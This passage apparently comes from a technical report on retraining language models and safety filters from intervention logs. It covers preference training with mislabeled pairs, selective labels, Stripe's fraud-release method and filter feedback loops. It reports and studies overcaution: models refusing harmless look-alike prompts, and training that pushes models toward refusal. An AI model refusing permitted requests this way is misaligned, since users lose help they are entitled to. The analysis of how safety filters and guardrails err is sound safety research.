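The table gives the result for β = 0.1. Its last column shows how much the odds of refusing rather than answering rise relative to the reference model.

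| Share of reversed pairs, r | Optimal gap | Increase in the odds of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Unlimited |
| 0.01 | 46 | About 9 × 10¹⁹ times |
| 0.1 | 22 | About 3.5 billion times |
| 0.25 | 11 | About 59,000 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | No change |

The probability of a 200-token answer is the product of its 200 token probabilities, so lowering each by only about 10% produces a gap of 22.

In the earlier hypothetical log, 9,900 of 18,900 interventions were mistakes, so r is about 0.52. If all those prompts formed one group, the optimal gap would be about −1, and training would leave the model's tendency to refuse them almost unchanged. Without review, training on the same log would push the model toward refusal without limit. Real logs contain many kinds of request, and a model can learn a different gap for each kind it can tell apart. Reviewed examples of wrongly blocked chemistry homework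 therefore do little to prevent mistaken refusals of questions about firework displays.

A developer who lacks the resources for review can assume an error rate instead. Conservative DPO assigns each pair a probability ε of being in the wrong order. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) writes its loss as a weighted sum of the ordinary loss under both orders, which is the formula above with ε in place of r. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes the effect as training toward a fixed distance from the reference. With ε = 0.1, the gap stops growing at 22 even if refusal is the preferred answer in every pair. But the same limit applies to correct and mistaken blocks, so the model still learns to refuse in both cases.

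Experiments suggest that this kind of correction helps only partly. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports randomly reversing up to 30% of the labels in a set of safety preferences. Ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the reversals. Conservative DPO's performance degraded more slowly but still dropped noticeably at higher reversal rates.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the effect of reversed labels on training for general preferences, not safety. An automated judge compared each model with one trained by DPO on correct labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. Ordinary DPO won 45.9% of comparisons when 10% of its labels were reversed, and 34.5% when 30% were. The win rate of a new method that concentrates its corrections on the reversed pairs stayed between 53% and 55%.

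A filter's mistakes cluster, so they are probably harder to correct than randomly reversed pairs. If a filter blocks every question about firework safety, the log contains no correctly ordered pairs of that kind to offset the error.

### Writing new tasks and tests

Developers can also treat the blocked answer as a sign of a wider weakness and write new prompts based on it. For the pyrotechnic request, they might write one version from a licensed display operator, one from a student solving a circuit problem, and one from someone who says they want to hurt people. For each, they specify what a good answer should contain and leave out. They train the model on some of these prompts through reinforcement learning, with graders scoring its new answers, and keep the rest for testing.

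This takes more work than copying or comparing logged text because someone has to write the prompts and specifications, but it lets training cover situations missing from the log, including harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Developers could save effort by using the filter's score as the reward, though the model might then learn to avoid triggering the filter instead of learning to be safe.

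In an early example, Xu and colleagues turned chatbot failures into both training data and a test, although they provoked the failures instead of waiting for them. They paid people to chat with several bots, try to draw out unsafe replies, and mark each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The team used 5,080 of the 5,784 conversations for training, 513 for tuning and 191 for testing.

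Xu and colleagues used the training conversations to improve the filter, a classifier that detects unsafe messages. On the test conversations, the new classifier scored 80.8 on a 100-point measure that combines precision with the share of unsafe messages caught. The best classifier without this training data scored 61.5. With the new classifier, 94.4% of BlenderBot's replies were safe, up from 87.2% with the earlier filter. They acknowledge that part of the gain reflects how closely the training conversations resembled the test.

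The people provoking the bots succeeded more often later in a conversation, probably because they had learned the bot's weaknesses. Developers who write a test from only the last logged message may therefore miss part of what caused the failure. Training the classifier on single messages instead of whole conversations lowered its score from 80.8 to 78.3. The drop was small, so most of the benefit came from the provoked failures themselves.

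### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

The calculation with g assumed that training moves similar prompts together. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly this happens between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look like them, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

Researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts. But the models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, although refusals made up less than 5% of the training examples. The smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% during the early and middle stages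 of training.

Their explanation starts from the fact that all prompts share the same parameters. When training adjusts the parameters to make a refusal more likely on prompt x, it may also change the response to another prompt, x′. The size of this side effect depends on

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ

z(x) is the list of scores the model gives to every possible first token of its answer, and ∇z(x) is a table of how each score would change if each parameter changed slightly. The superscript T means the second table is transposed so that the two can be multiplied. Lu and colleagues look only at the first token because an opening such as "Sorry" largely determines what follows. They divide the overall size of K(x′, x) by that of K(x′, x′) to get a single similarity figure.

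A toy model shows how training on a blocked prompt can also affect similar prompts. It has two parameters and one score, for opening with "Sorry". Raising the first parameter by 1 changes the score by 2 on a blocked prompt, 2 on a look-alike, and −1 on an unrelated prompt. Raising the second by 1 changes the score by 1, 0, and 2 on the same prompts. A training step on the blocked prompt raises the first parameter by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. The score then rises by 0.5 on the blocked prompt and by 0.4 on the look-alike, even though the model wasn't trained to refuse the look-alike. The score on the unrelated prompt doesn't change.

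In the real models, the similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes stayed high throughout training. This may explain why ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the models to tell them apart, though the measurement used only 25 prompts of each kind.

To fix this, Lu and colleagues added a stage called contrastive refinement before the refusal training. They used 500 harmful prompts and 250 look-alikes to train the model to represent the two groups differently. They applied this training to a middle layer of the network and froze the later layers. Under several assumptions, they prove that the similarity between the two groups' representations sets an upper limit on K. Lowering this limit doesn't guarantee that K falls, but they measured K afterwards and found that it had dropped substantially.

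The first figure in each table cell is for refusal training alone, and the second is for refusal training plus the extra stage. OR-Bench is a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and PHTest is a set of 3,269 such prompts.

| Model | Refused on OR-Bench | Refused on PHTest | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 28% → 17% | 25% → 14% | 72% → 81% |
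| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 29% | 20% → 9% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 41% → 15% | 15% → 10% | 93% → 91% |

These are large reductions in over-refusal, with little or no loss of safety. They are also more convincing than the results on XSTest, another set of look-alikes, because the extra stage trained on the XSTest prompts. Simply adding those prompts to the refusal training, with suitable answers, was less reliable. On OR-Bench, that cut the middle model's refusal rate from 66% to 47%, but it left the largest model's unchanged and slightly raised the smallest model's.

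For the two larger models, an automated judge preferred the answers given after the extra stage to those given after refusal training alone in only about 46% of comparisons. The Llama model also lost up to six percentage points on tests of general knowledge. The work does not show that the method scales to much larger models.

This stage needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and a reviewed intervention log could supply them because false positives are often prompts of this kind. Without review, those prompts would be grouped with the harmful ones, and training would make the model's representations of harmless and harmful requests more alike. The resulting refusals might also affect some users more than others.

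### Why the replacement matters

In the pyrotechnic example, the stock refusal differs from the blocked answer in length, tone and subject as well as danger, so the pair doesn't isolate the part of the answer that was the problem. A replacement that discussed safe practice but left out the firing details would isolate it much better.

OpenAI's safe-completion training aims to produce this kind of answer. The company's older refusal training taught models to decide from the request whether to help fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show that this approach was fragile. The o3 model, which was trained in the older way, gave full figures for the pyrotechnic request but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

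The newer method judges the answer instead. OpenAI first gives a model the relevant safety policy and has it write answers of three kinds: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays general, or a refusal with a reason and safer alternatives. Another model removes unsafe answers, and the model in training then imitates the rest without seeing the policy. In the reinforcement learning that follows, each answer earns

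reward = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as safer alternatives. The scores below are invented to show the effect.

| Answer to the pyrotechnic request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full firing details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General safety guidance and a checklist for the supplier | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

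GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with this method, gave an answer of the last kind. It declined to provide the figures, pointed to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist. On a clearly harmless request, a full answer would earn close to 1, so the same reward also discourages needless refusals, which pairs taken directly from a filter's log do not.

OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, an AI grader found the safe-completion version safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, its average helpfulness was more than one point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that difference comes from the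 scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and safety advice at least 2.

OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without showing them its policy or the models' names. The helpfulness column shows how often they judged each model's answer more helpful than the other's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
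|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completion training | 90% | 56% |

The test models provide better evidence, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. In that comparison, the share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two test models were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer to these prompts, graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. OpenAI made all of these comparisons itself, but the gain in helpfulness is fairly convincing because the AI graders and human reviewers agreed.

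A developer with a log of blocked answers could use this method, although OpenAI did not build it from such a log. They could discard the stock refusal, have the model write several new answers to the blocked prompt, and score each for helpfulness and safety. The best answer could become an example for the model to imitate or the preferred answer in a preference pair.

For a software agent, the replacement has to be an action that still works. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail called ReGuard that gives language-model agents a monitor and a fallback policy like those in robotics. They trained it by reinforcement learning in simulators, using outcomes such as collisions and overspending instead of labels on text.

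In a simulated driving task, a guardrail that could only block did not raise the success rate above that of using no guardrail, because stopping ended the attempt. ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with each of the three agents it protected. In a shopping task, the guardrail had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout with a limited number of changes. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while the same small model without the training succeeded from five. Eight carts are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the driving results also favor ReGuard.

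The driving task also showed that replacement actions must come early enough to work. Pandya and colleagues gave the blocking guardrail a recovery policy that had performed well on its own, but the success rate barely improved. The guardrail checked only one step ahead, so it often intervened too late for any action to prevent the crash. A log from such a filter would contain many of these late replacements, and a model trained to copy them would learn little about avoiding the danger earlier.

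Each ReGuard intervention produces a record of the situation, the rejected action and its replacement, which is the form of data that preference training needs. The simulator also shows whether the replacement worked. Pandya and colleagues did not retrain their agents on these records, and they note that many tasks still lack a simulator that can reliably report safety outcomes.

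## What does a filter's log leave out?

A filter's false positives almost never come to light. Suppose a filter stops a programming agent from deleting a folder that held only temporary files. The log then contains one more "dangerous" command, and nothing happens afterwards to reveal the mistake. False negatives are sometimes discovered, because if the filter lets a bad deletion through, somebody will probably miss the files.

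Data with this gap have selective labels, meaning the true outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision allowed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalized the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. If judges jail everyone with a certain kind of record, the data can't show whether any of them would have returned. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces an older, medical version of the problem to Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on verification bias, which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they select for a definitive examination.

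Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, let a model pick the 10 riskiest to jail, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 fail to return to court, the model chose better. The comparison is fair only if both judges receive similar cases, and it gives no information about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. A developer who had run a filter at two thresholds on similar traffic could make the same comparison, but it would give no information about traffic that scored above the higher threshold.

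Judges also react to things that aren't in the record, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so two people with identical files may differ in ways that matter. Software filters are easier to study in this respect, because developers can log everything a filter receives. The same problem arises when a human overseer makes the decision.

### Why a filter has to let some bad cases through

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied the same problem in learning theory. A learner accepts or rejects each item in a series and finds out whether it was right only when it accepts, just as a person finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

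A filter can make many more mistakes when it never learns whether its blocks were right. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests, 100 each of 100 kinds, and at most one kind is harmless. If it learned the right answer after every decision, it could start by blocking everything and would find any harmless kind after one wrong block. If it learned the answer only for requests it let through, letting through one request of every kind would produce up to 100 harmful responses, while never trying a kind would risk 100 wrong blocks if that kind was the harmless one.

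The 100 in this example is the square root of 10,000, and a similar square-root relationship holds in general. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can keep its mistakes to the order of √(L T log T), where T is the number of decisions and L, the Littlestone dimension, measures how complex the possible rules are. With full feedback, the learner need make no more than L mistakes, however long the series runs. Both results assume that one of the possible rules fits every case. *Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that L also determines how hard the problem is when some labels are wrong. Nearly all methods before *Deterministic Apple Tasting* chose at random when to accept a doubtful item.

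A learner that never takes this risk can go badly wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model multiplies a feature x by a number θ and accepts the case if the result is zero or more. Once θ is positive, every accepted case has x = 1 and a good outcome. Training on these cases, with no influence from the rejected ones, pushes θ to the highest value allowed.

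*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the equivalent trap for an AI agent that can execute only the actions its gate scores above a cutoff. If the gate scores a good action below the cutoff, the agent never executes it, and no outcome ever corrects the score. Choosing more randomly among the actions above the cutoff doesn't help, because everything below it has no chance of execution. The proposed fix is to guarantee every possible action some minimum probability of execution.

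### Stripe's random release

Stripe, an online payments company, did this on real payments. Michael Manapat, who worked on its fraud models, explained the method in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, and in more detail in a 2018 talk with the same title. A payment gets its label when the cardholder disputes the charge, sometimes two months later, so payments that the filter blocks never get one.

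In Manapat's example, engineers train a model on payments from January to September 2013, test it on October's, and begin blocking payments with fraud scores above 50. A year later they repeat the procedure with the same features and algorithm, but the new model is much worse because the first model has been removing the fraud it recognizes from the data that the second learns from. Manapat accepts that criminals also adapt, but says this doesn't account for such a large drop.

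Suppose there are 900 obvious frauds and 100 subtle ones, and the filter blocks 99% of the obvious frauds and 20% of the subtle ones. The next training set then contains 9 obvious frauds and 80 subtle ones. A model trained on it learns mostly about subtle fraud and may let obvious fraud through once it replaces the filter. Labeling every blocked payment as fraud would restore the missing examples, but it would also mislabel any legitimate payments the filter blocked.

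Stripe's first solution was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and wait for the outcomes. Manapat illustrates this with a million payments, of which 100,000 score above the blocking threshold of 50. Stripe releases 5,000 of those, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the filter's precision is about 80%. Since each released payment stands for 20, the estimated number of fraudulent payments above the threshold is 80,000. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and are allowed. The filter's recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is therefore about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

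The same weighting corrects the training data. Payments that the filter would have allowed count once, and each released payment counts 1/0.05 = 20 times, whether or not it was fraudulent. Under this method, called inverse-probability weighting, a case that gets through with probability e is given weight 1/e, so its expected contribution is e × 1/e = 1, the same as without the filter.

Releasing a flat 5% wastes money, however. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud, while one that scores 51 could easily have been blocked by mistake, so releasing the second kind teaches more and loses less money. Stripe therefore lowered the probability of release as the score rose, to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for the highest scores. Manapat compares this to a risk team giving engineers a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud let through on purpose, which they should spend where they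 are least certain. The system logs the probability of release with every decision. The table follows Manapat's example.

| Score | Probability of going through | Went through? | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Yes | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Yes | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.3 | No | Unknown | None |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Yes | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 0.2 | Yes | Fraud | 5 |

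With a threshold of 50, the blocked weight is 4 + 5 = 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. The total weight of fraud is 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. Engineers can test other thresholds on the same rows. A threshold of 62 would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 83%, while a threshold of 40 would give 60% precision and 100% recall. Five rows are too few to support a conclusion, but with millions of rows a team can compare many candidate filters without deploying each one.

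Manapat mentions two complications. The first is that the calculation assumes independent cases, but payments are often linked. A thief whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, so Stripe has to release or block a whole checkout session together. For a programming agent that tries a variant of a command after each denial, the filter would probably have to release or block the whole task, which makes each release more dangerous. The second is that rare releases get very large weights. A payment released with probability 1 in 10,000 counts 10,000 times, and Stripe's 90-day estimates of precision and recall jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

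The weighting also requires conditions that random release meets by design. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) lists two for a related estimate: whether a label is missing must not depend on the outcome, after accounting for the recorded information, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. Ordinary logs often don't meet the second condition. If the filter has always blocked questions about firework safety, for example, there is no released question to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often don't work on selective labels even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw.

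These talks are old, and Stripe has since rebuilt its filter. Stripe's *How we built it*, from about 2023, says that the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments but doesn't explain how the company measured this. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale*, a more recent guide, puts the figure below 0.05%. According to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a secondhand account, Stripe uses proprietary techniques to estimate what would have happened to blocked payments. It is unclear whether random release is still one of them.

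Stripe's recent guide also describes alternatives to blocking, such as asking the customer to pass an identity check with their bank. These alternatives produce some evidence that a block would not, because a customer who passes can complete the payment. But if a customer gives up, it is unclear whether they were a thief or just impatient.

### The price of a 5% release

In the hypothetical system with one million responses, the filter stopped 9,000 harmful responses and 9,900 harmless ones. The developer knows only the total, 18,900. If the developer released each stopped response with a probability of 5%, about 945 would get out, of which about 495 would be harmless. Multiplying 495 by 20 gives an estimate of 9,900 wrongly stopped responses.

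The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is √(N(1 − p)/p), where N is the number of wrong blocks and p is the probability of release. Here it is √(9,900 × 0.95/0.05), or about 434. A 95% range runs from roughly 9,050 to 10,750, which is easily narrow enough to show that about half the blocks are mistakes.

| Probability of release | Responses released | Harmful ones among them | Standard error |
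|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 189 | 90 | 990 |
| 5% | 945 | 450 | 434 |
| 20% | 3,780 | 1,800 | 199 |

The developer can get a more precise estimate from the same release by multiplying the harmless share of the sample by the known total of 18,900 blocks, which cuts the standard error to about 300. Varying the release probability by score also helps. Suppose 10,900 of the blocks scored near the threshold and included 8,900 of the mistakes, while the other 8,000 scored high and included 1,000. Releasing 8% of the first group and 2% of the second would let out about 300 harmful responses instead of 450. With Stripe's weighting, the standard error would fall from 434 to 389.

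Still, the filter was already missing 1,000 harmful responses, and a flat 5% release adds 450 more. Stripe could treat losses from such releases as a business expense because a fraudulent payment costs a known amount. That reasoning might extend to a chatbot's rude replies, but not to instructions for making a pathogen, where one release could do more harm than all the information gained is worth.

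### Judging a block without releasing anything

Missing labels are easier to recover for language models than for banks and courts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes hidden labels, which exist for every case, from labels that exist only once someone accepts the case. Whether a defendant will return to court is a label of the second kind, but whether an answer contains working instructions for a bomb is closer to the first, because the blocked text is in the log and a reviewer can read it.

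The developer can therefore draw the same random 945 blocks, send them to reviewers instead of users, and apply the same weights. This keeps harmful responses from reaching users, and the sample can be as large as the review budget allows. If an input filter blocked a prompt before the model responded, the developer can run the prompt privately and have reviewers judge the response, although the model might have answered differently the first time.

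The reviewers' errors then carry over into the estimate. Suppose they trust the filter too much and call 20% of the harmless responses harmful, while calling 5% of the harmful ones harmless. They would mark about 418 of the 945 as harmless, and the estimate would fall from 9,900 wrong blocks to about 8,370. This error is more than three times the standard error, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it. The developer could measure the reviewers' error rates by slipping in responses whose correct label is already settled, and then adjust the estimate. With these two rates, the adjustment gives the correct count of 495 harmless responses. It would be less reliable if the settled cases were easier to judge than the others, which seems likely.

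Doctors have tried a similar approach with outcomes that nobody can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies models that predict neurological recovery. Treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed, so experts guessed what would otherwise have happened. The study tests its models separately on patients with certain outcomes and on those with only an expert's guess, which it treats as useful but imperfect. A developer could likewise keep reviewers' opinions separate from observed outcomes, so that any disagreement between them stays visible.

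A reviewer who reads a blocked answer also can't tell what the user would have done with it. In the pyrotechnic request, the reviewer can confirm that the wiring figures were correct, but not whether the user was preparing a firework display. The reviewer can judge whether the text broke the policy, which is usually what the developer wants the filter to detect, but not whether it would have led to harm.

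For an agent's action, the missing label is mostly the kind that exists only once the action is executed. A reviewer can judge whether the user authorized a command to delete old branches, but may not be able to tell from the command what it would have destroyed. The developer can find out by replaying the command on a copy of the files and the server that has no connection to the real ones. The replay shows only consequences inside the copy, such as which branches disappeared, and not whether a colleague was relying on one of them. Emails, purchases and calls to other companies' systems are harder to replay because the other party has to be simulated too. Pandya and colleagues avoided this problem for driving and shopping by using simulators that contained the whole task.

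### Harms that were never stopped

An intervention log records only the cases where the filter intervened, so it omits the harms the filter missed. If the developer in the example reviewed all 18,900 blocks perfectly, they would find 9,000 harmful responses, all of them caught, and recall would appear to be 100% when it is actually 90%. This is verification bias again, because only the cases that looked suspicious received a definitive check.

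The amount of random review that measured wrong blocks to within a few percent is too little to measure missed harms reliably, because they are so rare among the responses the filter let through. Only 1,000 of those 981,100 responses were harmful, so a random sample of 945 would contain about one, with a 38% chance of containing none. Finding one would suggest about 1,040 missed harms in total, and finding two would suggest about 2,080, so the estimate depends almost entirely on luck. Reviewers would have to read around 98,000 responses to find about 100 missed harms, which would bring the standard error down to roughly 10%.

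Targeted sampling finds more missed harms by drawing from responses where harm is more likely, such as those scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the passed responses had scores in that range and included 600 of the missed harms. A sample of 945 from this group would find about 28, making it a much better source of training examples. It would find none of the other 400, which the filter scored as safe. Those are probably the more serious gap, because they include attacks that the filter doesn't recognize at all. Choosing the sample with a second classifier helps only with harms that classifier can recognize. The developer could also review 100 random responses from the remaining 961,100, but each would have a weight of 9,611, so a single harmful one would dominate the estimate in the way Manapat describes.

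User reports can reveal harms that no classifier flagged. They work well for card fraud because cardholders who lose money have a reason to complain. A user whose agent deleted the wrong files has a similar reason. But someone who got a chatbot's help with a crime has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Reports therefore over-represent harms to the user and harms that people notice quickly. They can also be mistaken or malicious, so they need review before anyone trains on them.

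Appeals provide evidence about wrong blocks from people who know what they were trying to do, but the evidence is biased because some users are more likely to appeal than others. If users appealed 10% of the 9,900 wrong blocks and 1% of the 9,000 correct ones, reviewers would receive 990 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. They would overturn about 92% of the blocks they reviewed, although only 52% of all blocks were wrong. If people expected appeals to fail, or didn't know that a filter had intervened, the number of overturned blocks could be tiny while the filter's error rate stayed the same. The same caution applies to figures such as those Meta publishes on appeals against its moderation decisions. Overturned blocks are still useful as corrected labels, but a filter retrained on them improves mainly for the kinds of users who appeal.

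## When does repeated retraining make a filter's errors grow?

A developer who reviews a random sample of the log still needs labels for everything else, and the filter's own verdicts are the cheapest. Reusing them creates a feedback loop because each filter's decisions shape the next filter's training data. An error becomes entrenched if it persists or grows because later training data repeat it.

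### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration and doesn't describe any real filter. In each round, people correctly label a random share h of the items, and the rest keep the filter's verdict. The true harm rate is p. If a share r of the training labels are "harmful", the filter trained on them flags k × r of the next batch. The share of harmful labels in the next training set is then

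next r = h × p + (1 − h) × k × r

until k × r reaches 1 and the filter flags everything.

Suppose p is 1% and k is 1.2, so the share of content each filter flags is a fifth higher than the share labeled harmful in its training data. Suppose also that the labels in the first training set are all correct. With h = 0.3, the share of harmful labels rises to 1.14% after one round and 1.26% after two, then settles near 1.9%. With h = 0.1, it rises to 1.18%, then 1.37%, and continues to grow faster each round. It passes 10% after 21 rounds, and after 48 the filter flags everything.

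The outcome depends on (1 − h)k, how much of any excess in one round carries over to the next. If this number is below 1, the excess shrinks each round and the rate settles at hp/(1 − (1 − h)k); otherwise the rate keeps climbing. For the rate to settle, human labels must make up more than 1 − 1/k of the training set, or one sixth when k is 1.2.

| Share of human labels, h | (1 − h)k | Share of harmful labels, starting from 1% |
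|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | Passes 10% after 13 rounds |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | Passes 10% after 21 rounds |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | Settles at 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | Settles at 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | Settles at 1.25% |

The rate can settle at the wrong value. At 1.9%, nearly half of the "harmful" labels must be mistakes, because only 1% of the items are harmful. The error disappears completely only if k is exactly 1, when any constant share of human labels brings the rate back to p. If k is below 1, the filter gradually misses more of the harmful items. With k = 0.8 and h = 0.1, the rate falls to about 0.36%, so at least 64% of the harmful items are labeled "harmless".

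The weakest assumption is that k stays constant. The hypothetical filter in earlier sections stopped 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. Suppose each new version does the same with whatever its training labels call harmful and harmless. When 1% of responses are labeled harmful, it flags 1.89%, so k is 1.89. As the labeled share rises, k falls, and it reaches 1 when the share is 9.1%. Without any human labels, the loop settles there, at about nine times the true rate of harm, which would leave the filter of little use. With h = 0.3, it settles at about 2.7%. A true runaway therefore requires k to stay above 1 as the flag rate climbs.

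### The general condition for convergence

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of predictions that change the data they are later trained on. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has influenced gives the same model back. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), their main theorem guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable model if

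ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For a model that estimates one rate by minimizing squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is (1 − h)k, so the theorem gives the same threshold as the recurrence.

The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl and curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Neural network losses generally aren't strongly convex, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a typical language-model filter. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that a single stable model may not exist if the loss isn't strongly convex or the model strongly influences its data. Even if one exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard, meaning no efficient method is known.

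Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, obtains a more hopeful result for strong influence. He assumes that the training labels contain a component, which he calls a stable signal, that doesn't depend on the model. In the recurrence, this is hp, the contribution of the human labels. He then adds regularization, a penalty on large outputs. A penalty of strength λ divides the right-hand side of the recurrence by 1 + λ. At h = 0.1, a λ of 0.2 reduces the carry-over from 1.08 to 0.9, so the loop converges.

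However, the penalty also determines where the rate settles. With λ = 0.1 it settles at 5%, with 0.2 at 0.83% and with 0.5 at 0.24%, although the true rate is 1% throughout. Hardt states that retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its size. A filter would therefore still rank responses correctly from least to most harmful, but the developer would need outside labels to set the threshold.

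The filter can even rank subjects wrongly if it exaggerates harm more on some than on others. Suppose two subjects are both 1% harmful and have h = 0.3, but k is 1.2 for one and 1.35 for the other. The first settles at 1.9% and the second at about 5.5%, so the filter learns to treat the second subject as nearly three times as dangerous. The same could happen with groups of users, such as speakers of a particular dialect.

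Hardt's analysis also suggests an early warning. Three consecutive versions are enough to estimate the carry-over, because each change in the rate is the previous change multiplied by it. At h = 0.1, the first two increases are 0.18 and about 0.194 percentage points, and their ratio is 1.08. A developer could therefore detect runaway growth after two retrainings, when the rate is still below 1.4%. This works only if nothing else changes the rate in the meantime, as a new kind of attack or an update to the base model would.

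### Loops with a fixed amount of error

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) study models whose outputs are added to a growing dataset along with new human labels. Suppose that training can shift some measure of bias, such as the share of images labelled "dog", by at most δ from its level in the training data. They prove that after any number of rounds, the total shift is at most δ/h, where h is the human share of the new labels.

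In this result, any constant human share is enough to limit the filter's error. With δ = 0.2 percentage points, h = 0.1 and a true rate of 1%, the filter would never flag more than 3%. In the recurrence, the flag rate can keep growing because the error is proportional to it. A k of 1.2 also adds 0.2 points when the rate is 1%, but it adds 2 points when the rate is 10%. To apply the bound, a developer would need evidence that the filter's error stays below a fixed limit even when its labels are distorted.

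The experiments included a mild case, in which an image classifier learned from a dataset where half the pictures were dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% of the new labels coming from the model, the share it labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 points, and its accuracy had improved because it had more data. A severe case used photographs of activities that the dataset associated mostly with women. Women made up 70% of the labels for these activities, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rate had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. More human labels made little difference because the first model's error was so large that the bound already allowed a rate of 100%.

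An example from the same work explains why a classifier exaggerates. Suppose a model can't distinguish doctors from nurses in a set of photographs, two thirds of which show nurses. Its best guess for every photograph is "nurse", so the share of nurses in its labels rises from two thirds to 100%. If it instead labelled a random two thirds as nurses, the share would stay the same.

A filter's verdict is a best guess of this kind. If 60 of 100 indistinguishable questions are harmful and the filter scores each at 0.6, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 logs all 100 as harmful. A developer who had stored the scores could instead assign the labels at random, giving each question a 60% chance of being labeled harmful. Many labels would be wrong, but the share labeled harmful would be about right, as long as the scores match the true frequencies.

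Taori and Hashimoto found a similar difference in text. They repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on data in which the model had written 80% of the new examples. When the model wrote by searching for the most probable continuation, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When it chose words at random according to their probability, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Toxicity did not increase under either method. The repetition under the first method exceeded the theoretical bound, which applies only to models whose error has a reliable limit.

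The theorem also assumes that the model affects only the labels, never the inputs. This is reasonable for holiday photographs but less so for a filter, because users reword blocked requests and attackers look for inputs the filter misses. The result applies best when a developer retrains only the filter and the requests it receives stay much the same.

### Loops that decide where people look

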